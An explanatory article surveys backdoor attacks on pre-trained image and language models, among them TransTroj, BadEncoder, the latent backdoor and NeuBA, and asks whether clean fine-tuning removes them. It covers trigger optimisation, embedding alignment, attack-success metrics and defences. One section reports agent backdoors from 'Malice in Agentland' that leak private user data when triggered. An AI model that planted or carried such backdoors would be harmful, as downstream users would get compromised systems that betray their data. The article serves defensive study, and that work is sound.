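# TransTroj and other backdoors that survive fine-tuning through embedding indistinguishability

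## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one party has trained on a large, general dataset and that others download and adapt to their own tasks. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the network learned in training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the model produces an output that an attacker chose. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents TransTroj, a backdoor attack on image models. The backdoor is meant to survive even after an unsuspecting user trains the model further on clean data.

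The simplest backdoors use a visible patch. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US traffic signs on photographs that included doctored copies of stop signs, each with a small yellow square added and labelled as a speed limit. The resulting network recognised unmarked signs about as well as one trained on clean data (89.3% on average, against 90.0%), but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. A user who tests such a network on ordinary photographs will not notice the backdoor, because none of them has the square.

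Besides triggers that look like stickers, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists faint patterns blended into the whole picture, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and slight geometric warps. TransTroj uses a faint pattern over the whole picture.

### One model, two rounds of training

An image encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Suppose a laboratory trains one on a million or more photographs and publishes it. An attacker downloads this clean encoder and trains it further to add the backdoor, a step called injection training. The attacker then uploads the altered encoder to a model hub, a public site for sharing models. A user downloads it, adds a small output layer for the classes of their task, and trains the result on a clean, labelled dataset, a step called downstream fine-tuning.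 Once the user is satisfied with the accuracy and deploys the model, anyone who knows the trigger can submit an image that contains it.

The attacker trains the model first and the user trains it later, and the literature tends to call both rounds "fine-tuning". Wang and colleagues write that they fine-tune the victim model to plant the backdoor, then fine-tune the resulting model again on each downstream task, for 20 passes over the data. The claim that a backdoor survives fine-tuning refers only to the user's round. The attacker has complete control over the injection training but cannot influence what the user does afterward.

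The attacker might be the original publisher, who plants a backdoor in its own model before release, or an outsider who republishes an altered copy of somebody else's clean model. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), an earlier attack on image encoders, considers both cases. The outsider has to get people to download the copy, and there is some evidence that this is feasible. A repository that impersonated an OpenAI model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026).

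That repository contained ordinary malware, a script that fetched a password stealer, and no learned backdoor. The five malicious repositories that a security researcher, Düzgün, found among 3.27 million public ones on Hugging Face also contained only ordinary malware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a news item on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that in the best-studied case someone had appended a Windows program to the model file, after the weights, and changed the template that formats conversations. Tools that look for hidden programs and suspicious instructions can catch this, but they would not catch a backdoor like TransTroj's, which consists only of slightly different weights.

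One altered encoder could also reach many users who never downloaded it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one family, an IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, some of them fine-tuned and many only compressed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models two or more generations from their original. A backdoor in the ancestor of such a model would have to survive several rounds of training by other people, more than most experiments test.

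### Embeddings and the classification head

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for an input is its embedding. It usually has hundreds of entries, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A good encoder gives pictures with similar content arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

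$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per picture. Photographs of two different dogs have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A truck at (3, −4) has a similarity of 0 with the first dog. An attacker then retrains the encoder so that the same truck, with the trigger added, has the embedding (8, 6). Its similarity with the first dog is now (32 + 18)/(10 × 5) = 1, even though its vector is twice as long, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

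The output layer that the user adds is the classification head, and it receives the embedding and never the picture. In the simplest case it holds one list of weights per class, multiplies each with the embedding and picks the class with the highest total. With weights (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "truck", the plain truck scores −1 as a dog and 7 as a truck. The triggered truck scores 14 as a dog and 2 as a truck, so the model calls it a dog. There is nothing wrong with the head. The user trained it on correctly labelled pictures, and it correctly associates that direction with dogs. An attacker who can place triggered inputs among the dogs therefore doesn't need to know the head, or even to wait until it exists. (Many heads also add a constant to each score, and then length does play a part, so a similarity of 1 makes the same verdict very likely rather than certain.)

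All this assumes that the encoder stays as the attacker left it.

### What the user retrains

Whether it stays that way depends on how the user adapts the model. In linear probing, the user freezes the encoder and trains only the head. The triggered truck then remains at exactly (8, 6), so the backdoor still works as long as the head learns to recognise dogs. In full fine-tuning, the user updates every weight, including those in the encoder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) studies this in models without backdoors and finds that the lower layers change while the head is learning, which distorts features from the original training. Over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate than linear probing on data like the training data and 7% less accurate on data unlike it. Full fine-tuning also threatens the backdoor,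 because the encoder learned it earlier and can forget it.

Parameter-efficient tuning is a family of cheaper methods between these extremes. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates the frozen pre-trained weights $W_0$ from a small set of learnable parameters $\Delta W$, and in the simplest case the user ends up with

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

LoRA, the best-known parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, builds the weight update $\Delta W$ from two small matrices. Adapters are small trainable layers that the user inserts between the frozen ones, as *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Pretrained Models for Instance Segmentation Tasks* (2026) explains. Visual prompt tuning leaves the network as it is and trains a few extra input vectors along with the head, according to the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025). All of the attacker's weights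 remain in the file under these methods, but this doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives, because the added parameters can still move the embeddings.

Some pre-trained models can be used without further training. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, the user compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is convenient but less accurate than training the model further. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues got 61.87% accuracy from a clean CLIP without further training, 78.48% with a classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder, and 83.88% with full fine-tuning. Users therefore have a good reason to fine-tune the whole model, which Wang and colleagues treat as the standard case.

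Earlier work often tested backdoors under milder conditions than full fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network with two hidden layers on its output, so their high success rates are not evidence that the backdoor survives full fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from their US sign classifier still did damage after retraining on Swedish signs, but the user in that test retrained only the last three layers.

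### Attack success rate and its base rate

Papers on backdoors mainly report clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to be the same whether the user starts from the backdoored encoder or the clean one. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

An ASR means little without a base rate. Suppose the trigger is added to 1,000 test pictures, divided equally among ten classes, and the target class is "dog". A clean model that classifies perfectly and is unaffected by the trigger will still label the 100 dog pictures "dog", so its ASR will be 10% without any attack.

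Jia and colleagues measured the base rate by showing triggered pictures to classifiers built on clean encoders. On STL10 and CIFAR-10, two balanced sets with ten classes each, it was 10.38% and 12.30%. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign it was below 3%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it was 37.53% with one encoder and 46.11% with another, because the target was the digit 1, the most common digit in the set. An ASR of 45% on SVHN could therefore mean the attack failed completely. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) uses the same baseline. Wang and colleagues adopted Jia's definition of the ASR, but their main comparison gives no baseline. One would have been useful because they optimise the trigger to resemble the target class, and such a trigger may lead even a clean model to assign some pictures to that class.

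One remedy is to leave the pictures that really belong to the target class out of the count, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) does. A perfect clean model then scores 0%. Real models make mistakes, however, and some of these land in the target class without any help from the trigger. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, a later attack on image encoders, therefore also report a stricter flip rate. It counts an input only if its true class is not the target, the model does not assign it to the target without the trigger, and the model does so with the trigger:

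$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{\,y\neq t,\; f(x)\neq t,\; f(x+\delta)=t\,\}}{\#\{\,y\neq t\,\}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its true class, $t$ the target class, $\delta$ the trigger and $f$ the user's finished model.

Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 pictures, the model classifies 18 of the 900 non-dogs as dogs without the trigger. With the trigger, it classifies 450 of them as dogs, including the same 18, and still classifies all 100 real dogs correctly. The conventional ASR is 550/1,000, or 55%. Excluding the real dogs, the ASR is 450/900, or 50%, and the flip rate is 432/900, or 48%.

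The choice of measure hardly matters with ten classes and a strong attack, but with two classes it can determine whether an attack appears to have worked at all. Jin and colleagues tested several backdoors on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with or without tumour, using "no tumor" as the target. On one encoder, an older method called Latent Backdoor had a conventional ASR of 57.02% but a flip rate of only 1.89%, so its trigger did practically nothing. Their own attack had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%.

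### What TransTroj's attacker has and lacks

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to a clean model's structure and weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model. The attacker also has unlabelled public pictures, called shadow images, to stand in for the user's unknown data. In the experiments, these were 50,000 pictures from ImageNet-1K, a standard research collection. The attacker also uses about ten pictures of the target class from the internet. Their average embedding serves as the reference embedding, the point where triggered inputs are supposed to end up. TransTroj first shapes a trigger and then retrains the encoder. The attacker never sees the user's dataset and cannot influence the user's training.

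These requirements are modest, but the experiments were slightly easier for the attacker than the description suggests. Three of the four models that Wang and colleagues attacked had been pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, so the "public" images came from the models' own training data. This overlap can make an attack more effective. When Jia and colleagues replaced shadow images from the encoder's training set with photographs of food, BadEncoder's attack success rate fell only from 99.55% to 98.15% on STL10, but from 98.30% to 84.80% on SVHN.

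The attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the user's model is running. TransTroj's trigger changes every pixel by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding it is easy for an attacker who can upload image files, but much harder for one who can only hold an object up to a camera.

The target class also has to occur in the user's task. Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic, meaning that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's dataset. They show that a single backdoor aimed at "sunflower" works on three different datasets, all of which have a sunflower class. If the user's task were to classify traffic signs, the triggered images would still have embeddings close to those of sunflowers, but the attacker could not predict which sign class the model would assign them.

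## Why clean fine-tuning weakens simple backdoors

Fine-tuning a whole model on clean data often weakens a backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in that data. Whether this happens depends largely on how the network stores the backdoor. Two toy models with a couple of weights each show why.

### A backdoor that clean data cannot reach

Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error on the current examples would change if the weight changed slightly. Suppose a model computes its score for the target class as

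$$z = w\,x + v\,s$$

Here $x$ is the ordinary evidence for that class in the picture, and $s$ is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. After the attacker's training, $v$ is 3. Suppose the target class normally scores 1 point too low to be chosen for a picture of some other class. The trigger raises the target score by 3, which is more than enough to close this gap, so the model predicts the target class.

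If $L$ is the error on a training picture, the gradient on $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot s$$

Every clean picture has $s = 0$, so this gradient is exactly zero throughout the user's training. The weight $w$ will change, but $v$ will still be 3 at the end and the backdoor will still work. (Many training recipes also shrink every weight a little at each step, whatever the data. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, 10,000 steps would take only about 0.1% off $v$.)

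In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that backdoored face and speech recognition models had neurons that responded to triggered inputs but were dormant on clean ones. They argued that fine-tuning leaves the weights of such neurons almost unchanged, because a neuron that no training input activates gets no update.

### How shared features cause forgetting

Now suppose that the trigger and the ordinary evidence feed the same hidden unit, $h = x + 3s$, and that the target score is $z = u\,h$. With $u = 1$, the trigger again adds 3. On clean pictures $h$ equals $x$, which is usually not zero, so the gradient on $u$ is usually not zero and clean training can change $u$. If the feature predicts the target class poorly in the user's task, training might lower $u$ from 1 to 0.2. The trigger then adds only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the margin of 1, so the picture keeps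 its correct label and the user has disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed.

The weight of 3 inside the hidden unit remains, however, because its gradient is zero on clean data. If a later round of training raised $u$ above one third, the backdoor would work again. Clean training also may not lower $u$ at all. In a task where the feature is more useful than before, it would raise $u$ and make the backdoor stronger.

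Liu and colleagues built a version of each backdoor that confined triggered and clean inputs to the same neurons, then fine-tuned both versions on clean data. If the gradient account were the whole story, the backdoors on shared neurons should have faded and the ordinary ones should have stayed. The attack success rates before and after fine-tuning were:

| Task | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor on shared neurons |
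|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign results fit the prediction well. In speech recognition, the ordinary backdoor weakened slightly more than the shared one, and in face recognition, fine-tuning removed both. This is probably because neurons that look dormant on average are not completely inactive, and they also depend on earlier layers, which clean data changes. The two toy models are therefore best treated as extremes, with most real backdoors somewhere in between.

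A backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning even if it shares neurons with clean inputs. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor that works as a small logic gate in the weights of a vision transformer, a common type of image model. The gate's neurons are active on clean pictures. A defender pruned 644 other neurons that were nearly inactive, then fine-tuned on clean data. The fine-tuning could restore accuracy but did not remove the backdoor. Clean training breaks a backdoor only if it changes the shared weights enough and in the right direction.

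### Fine-tuning as a free defence

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that ordinary fine-tuning removes most backdoors from pre-trained models without extra work, since users have to fine-tune anyway.

Their most relevant test used BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues. They planted the backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted the encoder to STL10. When they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier on top, the attack success rate was 99.8%. When they trained the whole model at a learning rate of 0.0003, the rate was 12.7% after one pass over the data, which is close to the base rate on STL10, so almost none of the backdoor was left. Wang and colleagues later used BadEncoder as a comparison for TransTroj and also saw it decay. The frozen baseline matters because some backdoors fail even without full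 fine-tuning. With an encoder trained on STL10 and adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen, so a low rate after full fine-tuning would not show that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

Sha and colleagues also trained whole classifiers on CIFAR-100 with five other kinds of backdoor, then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs. This removed the attacker's target class, so they checked whether images with the trigger were still assigned to a single class. For a BadNets-style patch on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Most of the other backdoors also weakened.

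Fine-tuning was much less effective at removing backdoors when the user's data was the same data the attacker had started from. In this test, the Blended backdoor, which mixes a faint image into the whole picture, still had a success rate of 97.8% after 100 passes over clean CIFAR-10 data. Sha and colleagues therefore proposed "super-fine-tuning", in which the learning rate repeatedly climbs to a high value and drops back. The high rates are meant to erase the model's response to the trigger, and the low ones to preserve its accuracy. This method reduced Blended's success rate to 8.1%.

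Even then, part of the backdoor seems to have remained. An attacker who could retrain a cleaned CIFAR-10 model restored its BadNets backdoor to 93.5% in two passes, but needed seven to plant it in a clean model at a similar level. The second toy model would behave the same way, because the hidden unit stays connected to the trigger and the attacker only has to raise $u$.

The paper's title overstates what can be concluded from these tests. None of the backdoors was designed to survive full fine-tuning. In every data-poisoning test, the attacker had also altered 10% of the training images, which greatly affected the results.

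### Separate and tangled features

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker has altered. They planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers at rates from 0.5% to 20%, then gave the defender 2% of the original training set, about 1,000 clean images.

Backdoors were easier to remove when more of the training data was poisoned. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, fine-tuning largely removed them. Retraining only the head brought every attack's success rate below 5% and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 1%, the same methods mostly failed, and the table gives the attack success rates at that level. SSBA uses a different faint pattern for every picture, and the label-consistent attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class,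 so their labels remain correct.

| Attack, 1% poisoning | Before tuning | Head only | Whole model | Encoder only, with a new random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 65.0% |

To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the embeddings of clean and triggered pictures for the Blended attack. At 10% poisoning, the triggered pictures formed a cluster separate from the real members of the target class. The head had learned to give both clusters the same label, and retraining it on clean data could stop it from giving that label to the triggered cluster. At 1%, the triggered pictures were mixed in with the target class, so a head that labels the target class correctly will also give the triggered pictures that label, just as the "dog"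 weights in the earlier example led to the triggered truck being labelled a dog.

The plots don't show why the poisoning rate has this effect. A plausible reason is that 5,000 poisoned images are enough for the network to learn the trigger as a separate category, while with 500 it relies on features it already uses for the target class. The plots are also two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

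The last column of the table gives stronger evidence. Here the defender replaced the head's weights with random ones, froze the head and trained only the encoder. The encoder had to move its embeddings to suit the new head, and the embeddings of triggered pictures mostly did not move with those of the target class. The success rate, averaged over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, was 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% before tuning to 91.8%.

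Feature shift tuning, their remedy, achieves a similar displacement with less damage. The defender starts with a random head, trains the head and the encoder together, and adds a penalty for resemblance to the old head:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_{\text{old}}\rangle \quad\text{with}\quad \|w\|=\|w_{\text{old}}\|$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error on clean pictures $x$ with labels $y$, where $\phi_\theta$ is the encoder and $w$ the new head. The second term is a penalty equal to the inner product of the new and old heads' weights, scaled by $\alpha$. If the old weights for "dog" were (1, 1), keeping them would give an inner product of 2, while (1, −1) would give 0 and (−1, −1) would give −2. Training to lower this penalty turns the head away from its old direction, so the encoder has to move its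 embeddings of dog pictures to match. The constraint on the length of $w$ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the weights larger.

This cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 0.5% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.1%. On traffic signs, the success rate fell from 82.1% to 0.4%. Training took 10 passes over the small clean set on CIFAR-10, and 50 clean pictures were enough to bring the overall success rate below 2%. On a larger pre-trained transformer, tested on a 200-class dataset, the success rate fell to 0.2%, but accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%, a loss many users would not want to accept.

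One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, suppresses the separation between triggered and clean embeddings, which makes it the closest of these tests to TransTroj. Feature shift tuning cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.0% to 1.4%. But Adaptive-Blend's attacker could only alter the training data, whereas TransTroj's attacker controls the injection training and can optimise directly for embeddings that are hard to separate. Feature shift tuning's penalty also requires the old head from the attacker's model. Someone who downloads only an encoder would first have to train a head on the frozen encoder, then push the tuned head away from it.

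### Language models and agents

The evidence from language models is less encouraging for the user. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools or operating websites. When the trigger appeared in what the agent read, the agent sent private user data or the user's goal to an outside server. An agent without the backdoor would almost never do this by accident.

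The first of two tests used Qwen models that had learned customer-service tasks for a retailer from data in which half the examples were poisoned. The trigger was a passage that looked like a routine privacy notice. All the models' weights were then fine-tuned on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from airline customer service and the rest from a general collection of tool calls. On 25 airline test tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 90%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which takes less compute, on 500 or 1,000 clean examples left the rate at 100%.

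The second test used an agent that operates websites. Doctored examples made up 25% of its poisoned training data, and the clean data came from the same source with those examples removed. Boisvert and colleagues regarded this as a strong defence because the model would see correct behaviour in a familiar setting. The attack success rate remained at 100%. The agents' task completion rate rose at first, so the models were learning from the clean data while keeping the backdoor.

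Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each task it completes, also barely weakened the backdoor in one experiment. A customer-service model whose training set was 5% poisoned went through three passes over 200 clean tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. This fits the first toy model. None of the clean tasks contained the trigger, so no reward depended on how the agent responded to it.

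These results also limit how far Min and colleagues' findings generalise. In image classifiers, backdoors from heavy poisoning were easier to remove, but in an agent, a backdoor from 50% poisoning survived. An agent's backdoor differs because the clean data contains neither the trigger nor the harmful action, which may leave fine-tuning with little to act on. The agent tests were small, and the customer service test used very gentle training.

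### Learning rate, steps, layers and tasks

How gentle the training is matters even when clean data can reach the backdoor. In the second toy model, suppose that $x = 1$, that the best value of $u$ for the clean data is 0.2, and that the error is half the squared distance from the score this would give. With learning rate $\eta$, the weight after $n$ steps is

$$u_n = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1-\eta)^n$$

The trigger stops working once $3u$ falls below 1. At a learning rate of 0.1 this takes 18 steps, and at 0.01 it takes 179. A user who stops after 100 steps at 0.01 still has a backdoored model, because the trigger still adds about 1.48.

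Sha and colleagues found the same dependence on learning rate in real image classifiers. At the small learning rate of the original training, backdoors remained strong after 100 passes over the data. At 0.1, the model lost them within one pass, though it also lost accuracy. More clean data helped too. Super-fine-tuning with a maximum rate of 0.1 left the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 with an attack success rate of 95.4% when it used a tenth of the training set, but 4.4% when it used a fifth.

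Learning rate probably also explains two results that seem to conflict. At 10% poisoning, Min and colleagues removed Blended with ordinary fine-tuning on a small part of the data, but in the earlier study it survived 100 passes over the full dataset. Min and colleagues used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, while the earlier study generally used 0.001.

The customer-service test in *Malice in Agentland* used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate used to implant the backdoor, and made two passes over the data in batches of 32 examples, for only about 60 to 310 updates. A higher learning rate or more updates might have weakened the backdoor further. But the website agents were trained at rates at least ten times higher, so a low rate can't fully explain why these backdoors persist.

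More training on the same data may not help if the model already fits that data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned backdoored models on all the clean samples available, to rule out a shortage of data. In tests of four attacks, the model stayed in a "backdoor region", where triggered inputs still get the attacker's answer, in every case except BadNets. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, similarly reports that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the magnitudes of the weights. It also reports the hypothesis that training cannot leave the minimum where it starts.

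Fine-tuning doesn't change frozen layers, so any part of the backdoor stored in them remains, but updating more layers is not always better. When triggered images form their own cluster, retraining only the head can separate that cluster from the target class. In Min's tests at high poisoning rates, this worked better than fine-tuning the whole model. When the embeddings of triggered and clean images are mixed together, the encoder has to change, and ordinary fine-tuning may not change it enough.

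Overlap between the attacker's and the user's tasks can help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. A model starts a new task with large errors, which produce large gradients and change its shared features, but on familiar data its errors are smaller and it changes less. This fits the image results, where backdoors mostly faded when models trained on CIFAR-100 were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but Blended survived retraining on the same dataset. It also suggests that clean data from the original source, which Boisvert and colleagues chose as a robust defence, may be a weak one.

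## Earlier attacks that tied a trigger to an embedding

A BadNets-style backdoor links the trigger to one of the model's output labels. A user who adapts a pre-trained model discards the old output layer, which removes the link. From 2019, attackers therefore tied the trigger to something the user keeps, either the embedding or the output of an earlier layer. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much of the network the user retrains, and the original papers made very different assumptions about this.

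### The latent backdoor

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) described a backdoor for a class that the published model doesn't yet have. In their example, an attacker alters a face recognition model so that it will later identify anyone with a certain tattoo as Elon Musk. The backdoor has no effect until a company fine-tunes the model to recognise a group of people that includes Musk.

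The attacker needs up to 50 pictures of the target class, plus pictures of other classes from a similar task, and first retrains the model on these. The trigger is a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the picture. The attacker adjusts its pixels until triggered pictures produce outputs at some inner layer $k$ that resemble those of the target class. Only then does the attacker train the backdoor into the weights, by minimising

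$$\ell\big(y,F(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(F^{k}(x\oplus\delta),\,\phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error on a clean picture $x$ with label $y$. In the second, $D$ measures the distance between $F^k(x\oplus\delta)$, the output of layer $k$ for the picture with the trigger, and $\phi$, that layer's average output for the target class. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the target class from the labels, and publishes the model with advice to freeze at least the first $k$ layers.

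A user who follows this advice cannot remove the backdoor, because the frozen layers turn a triggered picture and a real target picture into nearly the same numbers, and the later layers will treat them alike whatever they learn. With only the last one or two layers trainable, the attack success rate was 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single picture of the target class, it ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The test digits were 0 to 4 and the user's model had classes only for 5 to 9, so a clean model might have put about a fifth of them in the target class anyway, which weakens the result on digits. On faces, the backdoor also lowered the accuracy of the user's model to 91.8%, compared with 97.4% when it started from a clean model.

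Users could defeat the attack by ignoring the advice. In the face test, the backdoor sat at layer 14 of 16, and its success rate fell from 100% to 0% as soon as the user trained any earlier layer. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, they called only this one effective. They doubted that many users would adopt it, because training every layer on a small dataset leads to overfitting, and accuracy did drop in their test. Their doubt was reasonable for a face model with about 6,000 photographs, but it doesn't hold for the earlier CIFAR-100 example, where full fine-tuning gave the best accuracy.

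The latent backdoor attack already optimised its trigger to resemble the target class and trained the model to pull the features of triggered pictures towards the class's average. TransTroj uses both ideas, although Wang and colleagues list the latent backdoor's trigger simply as a patch. Together, the two ideas are evidently not enough for a backdoor to survive full fine-tuning, at least when the trigger is a small square and the features come from an inner layer.

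### BadEncoder

Jia and colleagues targeted the encoder's final embedding instead of an inner layer, and used no labels. They argued that applying the latent backdoor to an encoder would require a large labelled dataset covering the target class and the other classes. This may overstate the difficulty, since Yao's team reached 100% attack success on faces with four pictures for each of the other classes.

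BadEncoder trains the encoder to give triggered shadow images embeddings similar to those of a few reference images from the target class. It also keeps the reference images' embeddings close to those from the clean encoder, so that the user's classifier head still learns their correct label. Another loss term does the same for clean shadow images, which preserves accuracy on other clean images. The trigger is an ordinary patch. The attacker chooses a task and a class in advance and needs at least one picture of the class, but no data from the user. One encoder can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger.

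With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a user classifying traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and in most of the experiments it lowered accuracy by no more than one point. The encoder was frozen in these experiments, and when Sha and colleagues trained the whole model, the backdoor nearly vanished.

### Fixed vectors for unknown tasks

The latent backdoor and BadEncoder work only if the user's task includes the target class. Two attacks from 2021 avoid this requirement by mapping each trigger to an arbitrary vector. Any classifier the user builds has to assign that vector to some class, so all inputs with the trigger should get the same label.

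Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) described a neuron-level backdoor attack, NeuBA, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. The attacker continues the model's normal pre-training but adds a second error term, which measures how far a triggered input's embedding is from the vector assigned to its trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task, but can't choose which label the trigger will produce. To improve the odds of getting a desired label, Zhang's team planted six triggers with vectors far apart. The triggers were uncommon tokens for text models and small chessboard patches for image models.

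The user in these experiments trained all the layers. Across six two-class tasks, the attack success rate was between 91.9% and 100%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The label that a trigger produced depended on the random starting weights of the user's classification head, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from five different starts and reported only the best rate for each label. A real attacker can try all six triggers on a finished model, but that model has been trained from only one start.

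In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues developed the same idea for language models such as BERT. BERT adds a special token to each text, and classifiers commonly read only the output at that token's position. The attacker trains the model to produce a "predefined output representation", a fixed list of 1s and −1s, at that position whenever the text contains the trigger. A frozen copy of the clean model supplies the training targets for clean text and for all other positions. In their conference slides, they pointed out that most earlier attacks worked only if users retrained just the classification head. Their own experiments used full fine-tuning.

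They also chose the vectors more carefully. With two classes, the head's decision depends on the sign of $w\cdot v+b$, where $v$ is the vector, $w$ the head's weights and $b$ a constant. Two triggers with opposite vectors therefore produce different labels unless $b$ is larger in magnitude than $w\cdot v$. For example, if $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.3$, then $v=(1,1)$ gives 1.3 and $-v$ gives −0.7. For tasks with more classes, they divided the vector into three blocks and filled each with either 1s or −1s, which makes eight vectors for eight triggers.

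These eight triggers reached 95% of the classes in a four-class news dataset, on average over ten runs. On a nine-class YouTube dataset, they reached 67.8%, or about six classes. Doubling the number of triggers raised this to 82%.

Most of Shen's results count how many times the trigger must be inserted before the label changes, rather than attack success rates, because one rare word may have no effect in a long review. Nine unusual words, including "serendipity", needed 2.4 insertions on average in Amazon reviews. In a separate test, six mathematical symbols were each inserted once at the start of the text, and Shen's attack had an average success rate of 78.3%. The model that Zhang's team published averaged 31.0% in the same test, with one symbol working 98.7% of the time and the other five between 6.5% and 29.8%. Shen's team measured that 31.0% while presenting a competing attack, but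 it is closer to what an attacker would face than the best result over several starts.

Fixed vectors also make triggered inputs stand out, since they form a dense cluster far from clean text, as *Patronus* (2025) shows.

### An output that misses the intended class

Wang and colleagues designed TransTroj to address two weaknesses they identify in the earlier attacks. One is that an arbitrary vector may not correspond to the class the attacker wants. They plotted NeuBA's vectors with the embeddings of CIFAR-10 pictures and found that none of the vectors fell among the dogs, while most of the embeddings of ten dog photographs from the internet did.

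The original papers support this criticism. Zhang's labels changed with the starting weights, and Shen's triggers missed about a third of the classes on the YouTube dataset. The criticism matters less for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, or who can query the finished model to learn which label each trigger produces. An attacker who wants one particular label, such as "not spam", has to hope that some trigger produces it.

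TransTroj avoids this with its reference embedding, but like BadEncoder and the latent backdoor, it then requires the target class to occur in the user's task. Shen and colleagues had wanted to avoid that requirement.

### A trigger that resembles nothing in the user's data

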